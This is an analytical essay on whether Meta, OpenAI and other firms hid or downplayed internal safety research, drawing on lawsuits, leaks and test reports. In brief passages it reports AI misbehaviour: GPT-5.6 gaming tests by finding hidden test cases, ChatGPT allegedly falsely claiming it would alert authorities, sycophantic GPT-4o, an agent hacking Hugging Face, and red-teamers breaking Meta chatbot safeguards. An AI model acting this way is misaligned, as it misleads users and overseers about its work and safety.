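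If Morrison and Milliken are right, managers help create this kind of silence by the way they treat people who bring them bad news. A vice president who snaps at one worried engineer may never have to tell another to keep quiet. He may not realise he has had this effect, in which case it would be wrong to call the result suppression. But if he sees that people have stopped reporting problems, finds this convenient and does nothing, his inaction is very close to an order to keep quiet.

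Judges and investigators can look at what managers did to help bad news reach them. The judge in the Bank of New England trial told jurors to consider how the bank had informed its staff of the law, checked that they followed it, and responded to warnings. The same questions would apply to an AI developer. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. If its managers overrule testers who raise such concerns, they will find it harder to explain the decision as an oversight.

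## What happened to Meta's research on its effects on young users?

Meta resembles an AI developer more closely than a cigarette or oil company does, because it can study people through its own products, Facebook and Instagram. It records what users look at and how long they stay, and can survey them in the same app. Outsiders also know an unusual amount about what its researchers found. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, by researchers who argue that social media harms adolescents, announces a website cataloguing 31 internal Meta studies that became public through leaks or lawsuits.

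Much of the detail comes from Meta's opponents. School districts suing Meta and other platforms obtained internal documents in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records. Their lawyers quoted the documents in a November 2025 brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). They wanted to persuade a judge that the case deserved a trial, so they chose the most damaging lines, often only a few words long. The quotations are probably accurate, since Meta has the originals and could expose a false one, but the surrounding text might change what some of them mean. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claims proceed in February 2026, in her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), but that decision did not establish that the plaintiffs' account was true.

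### The Haugen documents

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on internal documents from Facebook, as Meta was then called. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked them to the press and Congress. The documents covered focus groups, online surveys and diary studies from 2019 onwards. In 2021 the company's researchers also surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers with records of their time on Instagram and what they saw there, the Journal reported. The researchers concluded that some problems were specific to Instagram, especially *social comparison*, in which people judge themselves against others' looks, wealth and success.

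In one study that included a survey of 2,503 users, one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Of those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram, as did 6% of those who had wanted to kill themselves. According to another document, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

These figures show what teenagers believed caused their feelings, and they could have overestimated or underestimated those causes. But the research was complete and the risk was serious, and the Journal concluded that the company played down such problems in public.

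After the leak, Meta released annotated versions of some presentations. The brief describes the notes as an attempt to obscure the conclusions, and some of the researchers were angry about them. One later testified that the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing". Another employee accepted that the company had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally for users' bad experiences. That distinction seems fair, since Meta was entitled to point out that a survey can't prove cause and effect, but this was no reason to ignore what the teenagers had said.

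The documents also describe an attempted remedy, Project Daisy, in which Facebook and Instagram tested hiding a post's like count from everyone except its author. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), the tests made likes less important to teenagers but reduced measures of advertising revenue and engagement.

### Two published figures

In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", its term for what others often call social media addiction. An executive told CEO Mark Zuckerberg that 55% had a mild problem and 3.1% had a severe one. In published research, the company estimated "as an upper bound" that 3.1% of American users experienced problematic use.

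If the brief quotes both documents fairly, this is downplaying, because the number of severe cases can't be an upper limit on all cases. In 2019, Meta's researchers also surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and put problematic use at 12.5% under a fairly strict definition. People had to feel guilty or out of control "very often" or "all the time", and just as often suffer harm to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Meta could object that a category covering more than half of its users is too loose to mean much, but that objection wouldn't apply to the 2019 result, which the plaintiffs say Meta never published.

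Another comparison in the brief is weaker. Meta reported publicly that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, while 6.7% of people in an internal survey said they had seen such material in the past week. Both figures can be true because, like ExxonMobil's two carbon costs, they measure different things. If each post has a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, someone who sees 140 posts has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one that does. Even so, a parent would probably have found the survey figure more useful, and one former employee called the public data "deliberately incomplete".

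### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Mercury, to find out how its apps affect people. They planned to work with the survey company Nielsen and ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while others carried on as usual. They would compare the groups' well-being, political polarisation, news reading and social lives, using surveys, the platforms' own logs and data from participants' phones.

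The project's main appeal was random assignment, which could show whether Facebook itself made people unhappy. Internal documents described it as one of Meta's "first causal approaches" to the question, and its design as much better than that of outside research.

The researchers began with pilot tests, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to slides from September 2020. Meta then halted the project, explaining internally that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the participants. People who keep reading that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and then say that they do.

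Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, questioned whether it was "really possible" to attribute the whole effect to media conditioning. A staff member wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried about how Meta would look if it withheld bad results and they leaked, and compared this to tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

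When the brief became public, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). He accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The underlying documents were not public then, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said Meta objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

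### How strong is a one-week study?

A randomised trial is better evidence about cause than any of the surveys Haugen leaked. But people who leave Facebook know they have left, and the researchers relied on participants' reports of their own feelings. The pilot also lasted only a week, and the first few days away might be a relief or might be the hardest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that short breaks can miss harms that build slowly, so the pilot could have understated the effect as easily as overstated it.

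The plaintiffs' account of the pilot also leaves out how many people took part and how much better they felt. Published experiments suggest that the true effect is small. In one described by Reason (2025), giving up Facebook or Instagram improved mood by an average of 0.038 standard deviations across six measures. That is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, told the magazine that this was far below 0.21, the level at which he would distinguish a real effect from noise. His threshold seems too strict for a product with billions of users, and a small average effect may include a large effect on a few people.

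A simple trial would need roughly 11,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.038. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* describes an experiment on about that scale, in which researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had some of them deactivate their accounts for six weeks. If Mercury's pilot was small, as pilots usually are, and still found clear differences, then either the true effect was much larger than 0.038 or bias and chance had inflated the differences.

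Meta's objection was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain why the company stopped. The researchers could have foreseen the problem in 2019, when they chose a design in which everyone would know their group and newspapers had been criticising Facebook for years. They could also have investigated it by asking people beforehand what they expected and checking whether those who expected no benefit improved too. *Mindsets Matter*, a paper on Meta's research website, examines how beliefs about Facebook affect the link between time spent there and well-being.

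Bad publicity could explain why people felt better without Facebook, but it could not have explained the opposite result. Even a sincere scientist would therefore have been more suspicious of the unwelcome result, so asking whether managers would have raised the same objection to a welcome one doesn't help much to judge their sincerity.

The pilot was a good reason to run the full month, but it fell well short of proving that Facebook causes depression. Mercury is best described as an abandoned study with a withheld pilot result, much like the version of Bellwick in which managers stop the loneliness study after six weeks. Economists outside Meta had already published a randomised trial on the broader question, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), so Meta was not the only possible source of evidence.

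### Meta's answers to the Senate

In December 2020, three months after the pilot slides, the company answered written questions from the US Senate. It answered "No" when asked whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and gave the same answer to a separate question about anxiety.

The plaintiffs call this a lie and cite Mercury as evidence. Mercury alone doesn't show this, because it covered Facebook users in general, and the brief doesn't identify any of the pilot's participants as teenage girls. Other documents are more damaging. The senators had asked what the company was *able* to determine, and its researchers had matched survey answers with users' behaviour as early as 2018. In the month of the Senate answers, a Meta data scientist wrote in an internal study that higher Facebook use was "correlated with worse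 psychological states". By the following year, Instagram's researchers were running the kind of surveys the senators had asked about.

Meta might say that it couldn't diagnose depression, or that it took "determine" to mean "establish reliably". Either answer would have been defensible if the company had explained it, but by answering only "No", Meta implied to the senators that there was nothing to ask for. Whether this was suppression depends on what the people who wrote and approved the answers knew about the research, which the quoted documents don't establish.

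### Research after the leak

Meta kept studying young users after Haugen's disclosures. In 2022 it surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85% of those in the United States agreed that social media can be addictive. In 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results, 28% had trouble controlling their use of Instagram. The same year, other researchers surveyed 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in twelve countries. The plaintiffs say Meta has never disclosed the results of either 2023 study.

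The research appears to have become harder to do. The school-year study started only after the "resolution of a senior leadership-level legal escalation", which suggests somebody had objected. In a message about the study, someone asked colleagues not to give it a catchy acronym, because that would sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

Staff also had trouble getting resources. In August 2021 Clegg told Zuckerberg that the company's well-being work was understaffed, and in November he sent a smaller request. According to the brief, Zuckerberg answered neither, and the extra staff never came. Both requests were for well-being work in general, so their failure is only indirect evidence that Meta cut research. That October, Arturo Béjar, a former head of Facebook's user protection team who had returned as a consultant, wrote to Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users said they had had a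 bad or harmful experience in the previous week, and he also got no reply. Unlike GM's chief executive, who reportedly knew few details of the ignition defect, Zuckerberg had received the figures directly.

### Virtual reality

In 2025 four current and former employees gave Congress internal documents about Meta's virtual-reality headsets. They alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including by deleting or editing evidence of harm. They also alleged that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, such as data on children using the headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the documents show that staff had worried since 2017 about children lying about their age to use products meant for older people. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

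Privacy is a serious reason to delete research material. US law restricts what companies may collect from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and a researcher who unexpectedly interviews a ten-year-old may have to delete the recording. But a company can usually remove a child's name and keep the finding, so Meta's explanation is a good one if the deleted passages identified children, but not if they described what had happened to unnamed children.

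If the allegation about advice not to collect data is true, Meta deliberately left at least some risks unstudied, and its files would contain no findings about them. No court has ruled on these allegations.

### The verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. According to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, the jurors found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health, and that it had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people. The company said it would appeal.

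The jury's verdict is a finding about what Meta knew, as well as about the harm its products did. But the concealment it describes concerned sexual exploitation, so the verdict doesn't establish that Meta hid its research on depression or body image. Juries also don't explain their reasoning at length, the way Judge Kessler did in the tobacco case.

A Los Angeles jury also found Meta to blame for social media addiction in young users. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

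The other results were settlements, which left the claims undecided. Breathitt County in Kentucky was due to be the first school district to go to trial in the federal litigation, but Meta and the other defendants had all settled with it by May, according to Motley Rice, a law firm for the plaintiffs. As a result, no jury in that case ruled on the Mercury documents.

The states' case got further. In June Judge Rogers refused to dismiss it because the two sides genuinely disputed the facts about alleged deception, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. The trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland in August, and the states accused Meta of hiding research, according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Béjar testified that Meta had put profit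 before safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending the company's record when the parties settled on 26 August. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and settled separately with Texas for more than $1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that $12 billion is guaranteed, while most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta must also limit teenagers' time on its apps and hide like counts from them by default, nearly seven years after it tested hiding like counts in Project Daisy.

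Meta admitted no wrongdoing. On the day of the settlement, Virginia's attorney general said the company had "intentionally deceived the public" for years, but that remains an allegation. The deal still needed Judge Rogers's approval when the parties announced it. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents will check whether the company keeps to the agreement. The auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general and publish summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. The auditor also won't have access to legally privileged material, which would probably include any advice from Meta's lawyers about what its researchers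 should avoid collecting.

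## What do the chatbot lawsuits say AI companies knew?

The school districts and states that sued Meta could quote its internal research. Most people suing AI developers had no such documents when they filed, so their lawyers inferred what the companies knew from press reports, resignations and the users' own chats. OpenAI alone faced about 80 injury and state lawsuits in the United States by October 2026, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026).

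In these suits, "the company knew" can mean three things. Staff may have known that a design was risky in general, for example that a warm, agreeable chatbot would attract lonely people and tell them what they wanted to hear. They may have run a test in which the chatbot failed in a specific way, such as encouraging someone who mentioned suicide. Or they may have known that a particular user was in danger. Evidence for one of these doesn't prove another, though lawyers sometimes present it as if it did.

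| Case | What the company allegedly knew | Main support | Company's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) | Google had judged the founders' earlier chatbot too dangerous to release | Press reports, the founders' remarks, the user's chats | Chatbot output is protected speech, and the service has new safeguards | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (August 2025) | GPT-4o's design was dangerous, and OpenAI's software had flagged this user | The user's chats, OpenAI's published rules, press reports | He misused ChatGPT, which urged him to get help more than 100 times | No judgment reported |
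| Seven suits against OpenAI (November 2025) | Staff had warned that GPT-4o was sycophantic and manipulative | Users' chats, press reports, OpenAI's statements | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people to help | No judgment reported |
| Carrier and Lines suits against OpenAI (2026) | OpenAI rushed its testing and stored what suicidal users wrote | Users' chats, press reports, resignations, testimony from another trial | No detailed reply reported | No judgment reported |
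| Florida (June 2026) and eight other states (October 2026) against OpenAI | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe despite warnings from insiders | Press reports, whistleblowers, public statements | To the eight states: ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many rivals lack | Pending in October 2026 |
| New Mexico's chatbot evidence against Meta (2026) | A chatbot failed safety tests, and staff objected to plans for companion chatbots | Internal documents from discovery | Meta never launched the product it tested, and the state quoted messages selectively | The reported verdict concerned other harms |

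### Warnings about the design

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, the company's companion chatbot service. The company's founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google had internally judged the technology too dangerous to release. If that is true, Google had something close to an internal finding that the design was dangerous.

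In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including one against Google. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so her ruling did not establish what Google knew. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, and no court tested the claim. By then Character Technologies had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. In a separate suit, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that the company had left other harmful features available to them.

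The suits against OpenAI rely heavily on statements by people who left the company. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, lawyers for Michael Lines, a Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, wrote that "Defendants knew their product was dangerous." To support this, they quote Jan Leike, a head of safety research who resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They also quote an anonymous employee on the hurried launch of GPT-4o, and former executives who accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of dishonesty.

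Some of those executives spoke under oath at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that Altman had decided to launch another model without a review by the company's internal safety board. Their testimony is serious evidence about how OpenAI was run, but a skipped review makes it less likely that the company had a finding to hide. Leike's team worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control, and he didn't mention users in distress in his remark.

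In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" in a press release, Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The suit, Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), is more cautious. In it, the state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and makes every other allegation on "information and belief", the usual phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but can't yet prove. The complaint's footnotes cite mostly news articles, published studies and OpenAI's website.

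Part of Florida's argument about what OpenAI knew is weak. The state quotes Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", which he made seven years before ChatGPT existed and which has nothing to do with how a chatbot might harm a depressed teenager. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is better evidence, since it warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when someone entered an unsafe request. OpenAI published that finding, but Florida can still argue that the company downplayed it, since the state also describes advertisements that promote ChatGPT for health and family business without mentioning that it makes mistakes. ExxonMobil's advertisements went further by casting doubt on climate science.

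Florida also underuses some of its evidence. It cites the four-week trial in which heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier, but calls it an MIT Media Lab study and doesn't mention that OpenAI helped to run it. OpenAI had raised the subject earlier, in the August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, where it reported that some early testers had used language that might indicate they were forming a bond with the model, and that this needed more study. Together these documents are good evidence that OpenAI knew the design carried a general risk of emotional attachment, but they do little to show that it concealed the risk, because they were public.

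Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states share lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages. The suits are therefore not the result of eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states rely on whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that OpenAI *should* be aware of the dangers, which is a weaker claim than saying it was aware.

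The states may not need to prove that OpenAI knew about the risk. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and a company can make such claims about a risk it never studied. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about an AI agent that hacked the company Hugging Face, but these concern a different risk and don't help show what OpenAI knew about suicidal users.

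OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, and that it had built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August 2026, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with extra safeguards and parental controls. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could easily include a small number who talk to it for hours, like the people the suits are about.

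### Did OpenAI test GPT-4o for only one week?

Lawyers in many of the GPT-4o suits allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. Tech Justice Law makes the allegation most fully in its *Complaint* for Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. The *Complaint* alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new model on 14 May, brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May, and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The lawyers say OpenAI spent more than six months on safety testing for GPT-4, an earlier model.

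The claim comes from a Washington Post article of July 2024. An anonymous employee told the paper that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". A member of the preparedness team, which checks models for catastrophic risks such as help with making weapons, conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said the team had completed its tests. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Since a critic and a member of the testing team gave similar accounts, the one-week schedule is fairly well supported.

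The hurried week of testing before GPT-4o's launch was for catastrophic risks. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked with versions of the model from early March, over two months before the launch. Some of those versions were unfinished, so this doesn't prove the testing was adequate, but it does mean that testing as a whole lasted longer than a week. The hurried tests were also the wrong kind to catch the harm in these lawsuits. Another month of checking whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon would probably have taught OpenAI very little about how it treated a suicidal user after weeks of conversation.

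Some of the other evidence is weaker. Carrier's lawyers quote a tester who called the reduced testing time "reckless", but the quotation comes from a Financial Times article published in April 2025, eleven months after the launch, and the tester appears to have been talking about a later model, o3. More usefully, they quote someone who had tested GPT-4 and said some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into testing, which a one-week schedule would have missed. Neither Tech Justice Law nor the Florida Attorney General gives a separate source for the claim that Altman personally overruled the safety staff. An email confirming the claim could make it one of the most important facts in the litigation, especially if it showed what the staff had wanted to test.

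The timing also complicates Carrier's case. Her lawyers say that ChatGPT kept answering Alice appropriately throughout 2024, although GPT-4o became her default model that May. They blame updates in the following months, and a memory feature that drew on her earlier chats. Testing in May 2024 could not have covered changes that OpenAI made afterwards. The company's testing before each update would be more relevant.

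OpenAI has already said that it had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in late April 2025. This helps the Carrier family, because Alice was using ChatGPT during those months. It helps Lines less, because he attempted suicide in March, before the update. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in *Raine v. OpenAI*, also died before it, on 11 April. OpenAI has admitted that staff had discussed sycophancy "for a while", which might cover the earlier versions that Lines and Raine used, but the company hasn't said when the discussions began.

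Even if the one-week claim is entirely true, it is evidence that OpenAI tested too briefly to find the risk. The plaintiffs can fairly call this careless or even reckless, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI already knew. The lawyers in the Carrier suit write that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", and then quote its admission that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". The admission suggests that OpenAI had overlooked something.

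The lawyers have a stronger case when they allege that the company "understood, or should have understood" that people in distress were especially likely to form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. The law often requires no more than that. In California, a company can be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger that was knowable when it sold the product, even if no one at the company knew of it.

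The same gap between dates weakens the seven suits that the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed in November 2025 over four deaths and three mental health crises. They alleged that OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The warnings from the time of the launch that have become public were about hurried testing. The nearest thing to a warning about sycophancy came almost a year later, when expert testers said the April 2025 update felt slightly off.

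### What OpenAI's own tests showed

OpenAI has published some evidence that ChatGPT could fail people who were thinking about suicide, but only after the deaths in these cases. On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, the company wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October it reported results on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. A new version of GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version released in August.

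So the August version broke the rules in 23% of the test conversations. OpenAI had chosen hard ones, and the rate in ordinary use would have been much lower. But OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a small failure rate in those conversations would affect a lot of people.

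For the lawsuits, it matters when OpenAI's staff first learned of the decline in long conversations. If an engineer measured it in 2024 and the company went on telling parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, OpenAI withheld the finding and downplayed the risk. If nobody measured it until the summer of 2025, OpenAI disclosed it fairly quickly. The public documents don't give the date, though OpenAI's internal records should.

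### Did OpenAI know that a particular user was in danger?

A chat log is excellent evidence of what a user wrote and how the chatbot replied, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI read the conversation.

The Raine family's lawyers say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Tech Justice Law says Alice Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with her. Joshua Enneking, whose family brought one of the November 2025 suits, asked ChatGPT what would happen if he described an imminent plan. The Florida Attorney General says ChatGPT told him it would alert the authorities and then did not, which would mean it gave him false information about OpenAI's safeguards.

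The rule that a company knows what its employees learn at work is little help here, because moderation software isn't an employee. If the software gave a message a high score and nobody saw it, OpenAI doesn't seem to have known Adam was suicidal in the way a teacher or a nurse might have. A California law quoted in the Carrier suit stops developers from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. This prevents OpenAI from blaming ChatGPT, but it doesn't obviously mean the company knows everything users type.

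This doesn't help OpenAI much. It built the software to find people at risk, described it publicly as a safeguard, and decided what would happen after a high score. If usually nothing happened, somebody had made that product decision in advance. The Raine family's amended complaint, citing OpenAI's published rules for its models, alleges that the company had once told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and in May 2024 told it to stay in the conversation instead. Changing the rule shows that staff had thought about suicidal users as a group, even if nobody had heard of Adam.

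It can be reasonable for a chatbot to stay in the conversation, since someone who has just confided in it may take a refusal badly. Privacy also makes it harder to intervene. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Many users would be horrified to learn that an employee was reading theirs. But OpenAI had other options that didn't involve the police, such as letting parents link their accounts to their children's, which it introduced a month later.

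In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that his lawyers had quoted his chats selectively. A jury can legitimately consider his history and the missing context. OpenAI also called his use of the product "unforeseeable", which is much less convincing. The company must have foreseen that people might use ChatGPT for self-harm, because the terms it accuses him of breaking forbid it.

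OpenAI has made a similar argument in a woman's lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The gunman had used ChatGPT before the shooting. The company told a federal court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In at least one case, people at OpenAI did know that a particular user's account was worrying. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had reviewed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June, and that some of them wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account, and said it had seen no sign of a credible and imminent plan. The dispute is about whether people at the company judged the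 danger properly. Hindsight can easily make us unfair to them, because they presumably review many frightening conversations that lead to nothing. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026.

### Meta's chatbot tests and messages

New Mexico obtained internal documents about chatbots through discovery in its case against Meta, which went to trial in February 2026. OpenAI's opponents mostly lack such documents.

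A red-teaming report from June 2025 described testers' attempts to make an unreleased chatbot product break Meta's content rules. The testers succeeded in 66.8% of attempts involving child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of attempts in a category that combined sex crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of attempts involving suicide and self-harm. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University who testified for the state, presented the figures in court.

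These numbers show that the safeguards were weak. They don't mean that more than half of ordinary conversations about suicide would have gone wrong, because red-teamers set out to cause failures. Nobody has yet produced test results this specific about GPT-4o.

Meta answered that the tests were why it never launched the product. If that is true, the report shows red-teaming working as intended, and it would be perverse to punish a company for finding a fault and keeping the product off the market. There would also have been no users to warn, so it shouldn't worry us if Meta kept the finding to itself.

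But Meta had other chatbots on the market. It had let people create their own AI characters since 2024 and didn't suspend teenagers' access to such characters until January 2026. The June report doesn't show how those chatbots behaved, but it gave Meta a strong reason to run the same tests on them. If staff ran those tests and got similar results, Meta's answer about the unreleased product would look evasive. If they didn't run them, Meta left the risk in its released chatbots unstudied for longer than it should have.

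Reuters reported in January 2026 that the state had also quoted internal messages about minors and companion chatbots. Two years earlier, Meta's head of child safety policy had objected to letting adults have romantic conversations with characters who were supposed to be under 18, and the company's global head of safety agreed. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. The employee said the product's managers had refused and had attributed the decision to Mark Zuckerberg.

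Meta accused New Mexico of choosing its documents selectively. It said even these messages showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. The employee's message is a second-hand account of his decision, so it is weaker evidence about him than about the argument among his staff. None of the messages included a measure of how often minors were harmed. But the warnings were about particular features and came from the people responsible for child safety, so they are much stronger evidence about these chatbots than Leike's remark is about ChatGPT.

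Meta's written rules are harder to explain away than its messages, because people who approved a rule allowing a behaviour can't claim, as chatbot developers often can, that nobody expected it. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about internal Meta documents that had authorised its chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Meta said the examples were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them.

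### What the courts have found

No court appears to have found that an AI developer knew its chatbot was dangerous. Garcia's case ended in a settlement. Many of the private suits against OpenAI are part of a single coordinated proceeding in California, and Bernard and Hendrix say the claims by Florida and the other eight states are still awaiting consideration. Meta also develops AI, but reports of the March 2026 verdict in New Mexico don't indicate that the jurors decided what the company knew about its chatbots.

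Only New Mexico's allegations rest on unpublished internal tests that outsiders have seen. Garcia alleged that Google had reached a similar internal judgement but never had the chance to prove it. The case against OpenAI combines the company's own published research with inferences from resignations, anonymous quotations and chat logs. The inferences are strongest on the general risk of emotional attachment and weakest on the claim that tests had shown how GPT-4o would treat suicidal users.

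Better evidence may come from a coalition of state attorneys general, which had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics by June 2026. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). A verdict might not settle the question, because a jury can find a product defective without deciding what anyone at the company knew.

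## Do AI developers' safety reports match what they found internally?

People suing OpenAI have mostly had to rely on what the company chose to publish. Its fullest accounts of its models' faults are its system cards. If OpenAI omitted a bad result from a card or understated it, few outsiders could tell. The same is true of its competitors.

### From a test to a line in a card

Suppose Bellwick, the invented chatbot company, is about to release a new model and wants to know whether it encourages lonely people to avoid their friends. Staff write 500 test conversations, and grading software marks 60 of the model's replies as failures (12%). The psychologist reads those 60 and judges 25 of them harmless, which lowers the rate to 7%. After engineers retrain the model, the psychologist counts 20 failures (4%), and Bellwick releases the new version. Someone has to summarize all this in a card that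 covers dozens of tests, and a lawyer reads the draft.

Bellwick might print only the 4%, which seems fair because that figure describes the version people will use. But if Bellwick announced that retraining had cut failures from 12% to 4%, it would be comparing the software's count with the psychologist's more lenient one, and more than half of the improvement would come from the change of grader. Bellwick might also write that the model "generally supports users' friendships", or drop the test because the card is already long.

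A test result can depend heavily on how the test is scored. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on tasks by itself. The model often reached correct answers through shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases, without solving the problem. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the result was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A developer could truthfully quote either number alone and still give readers a poor idea of the model.

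### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | What Bellwick might do | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Publish a card that never mentions the friendship test | A record that staff finished the test before publication |
| Delay | Release the model in March and the card in May | The date of the result, as well as both release dates |
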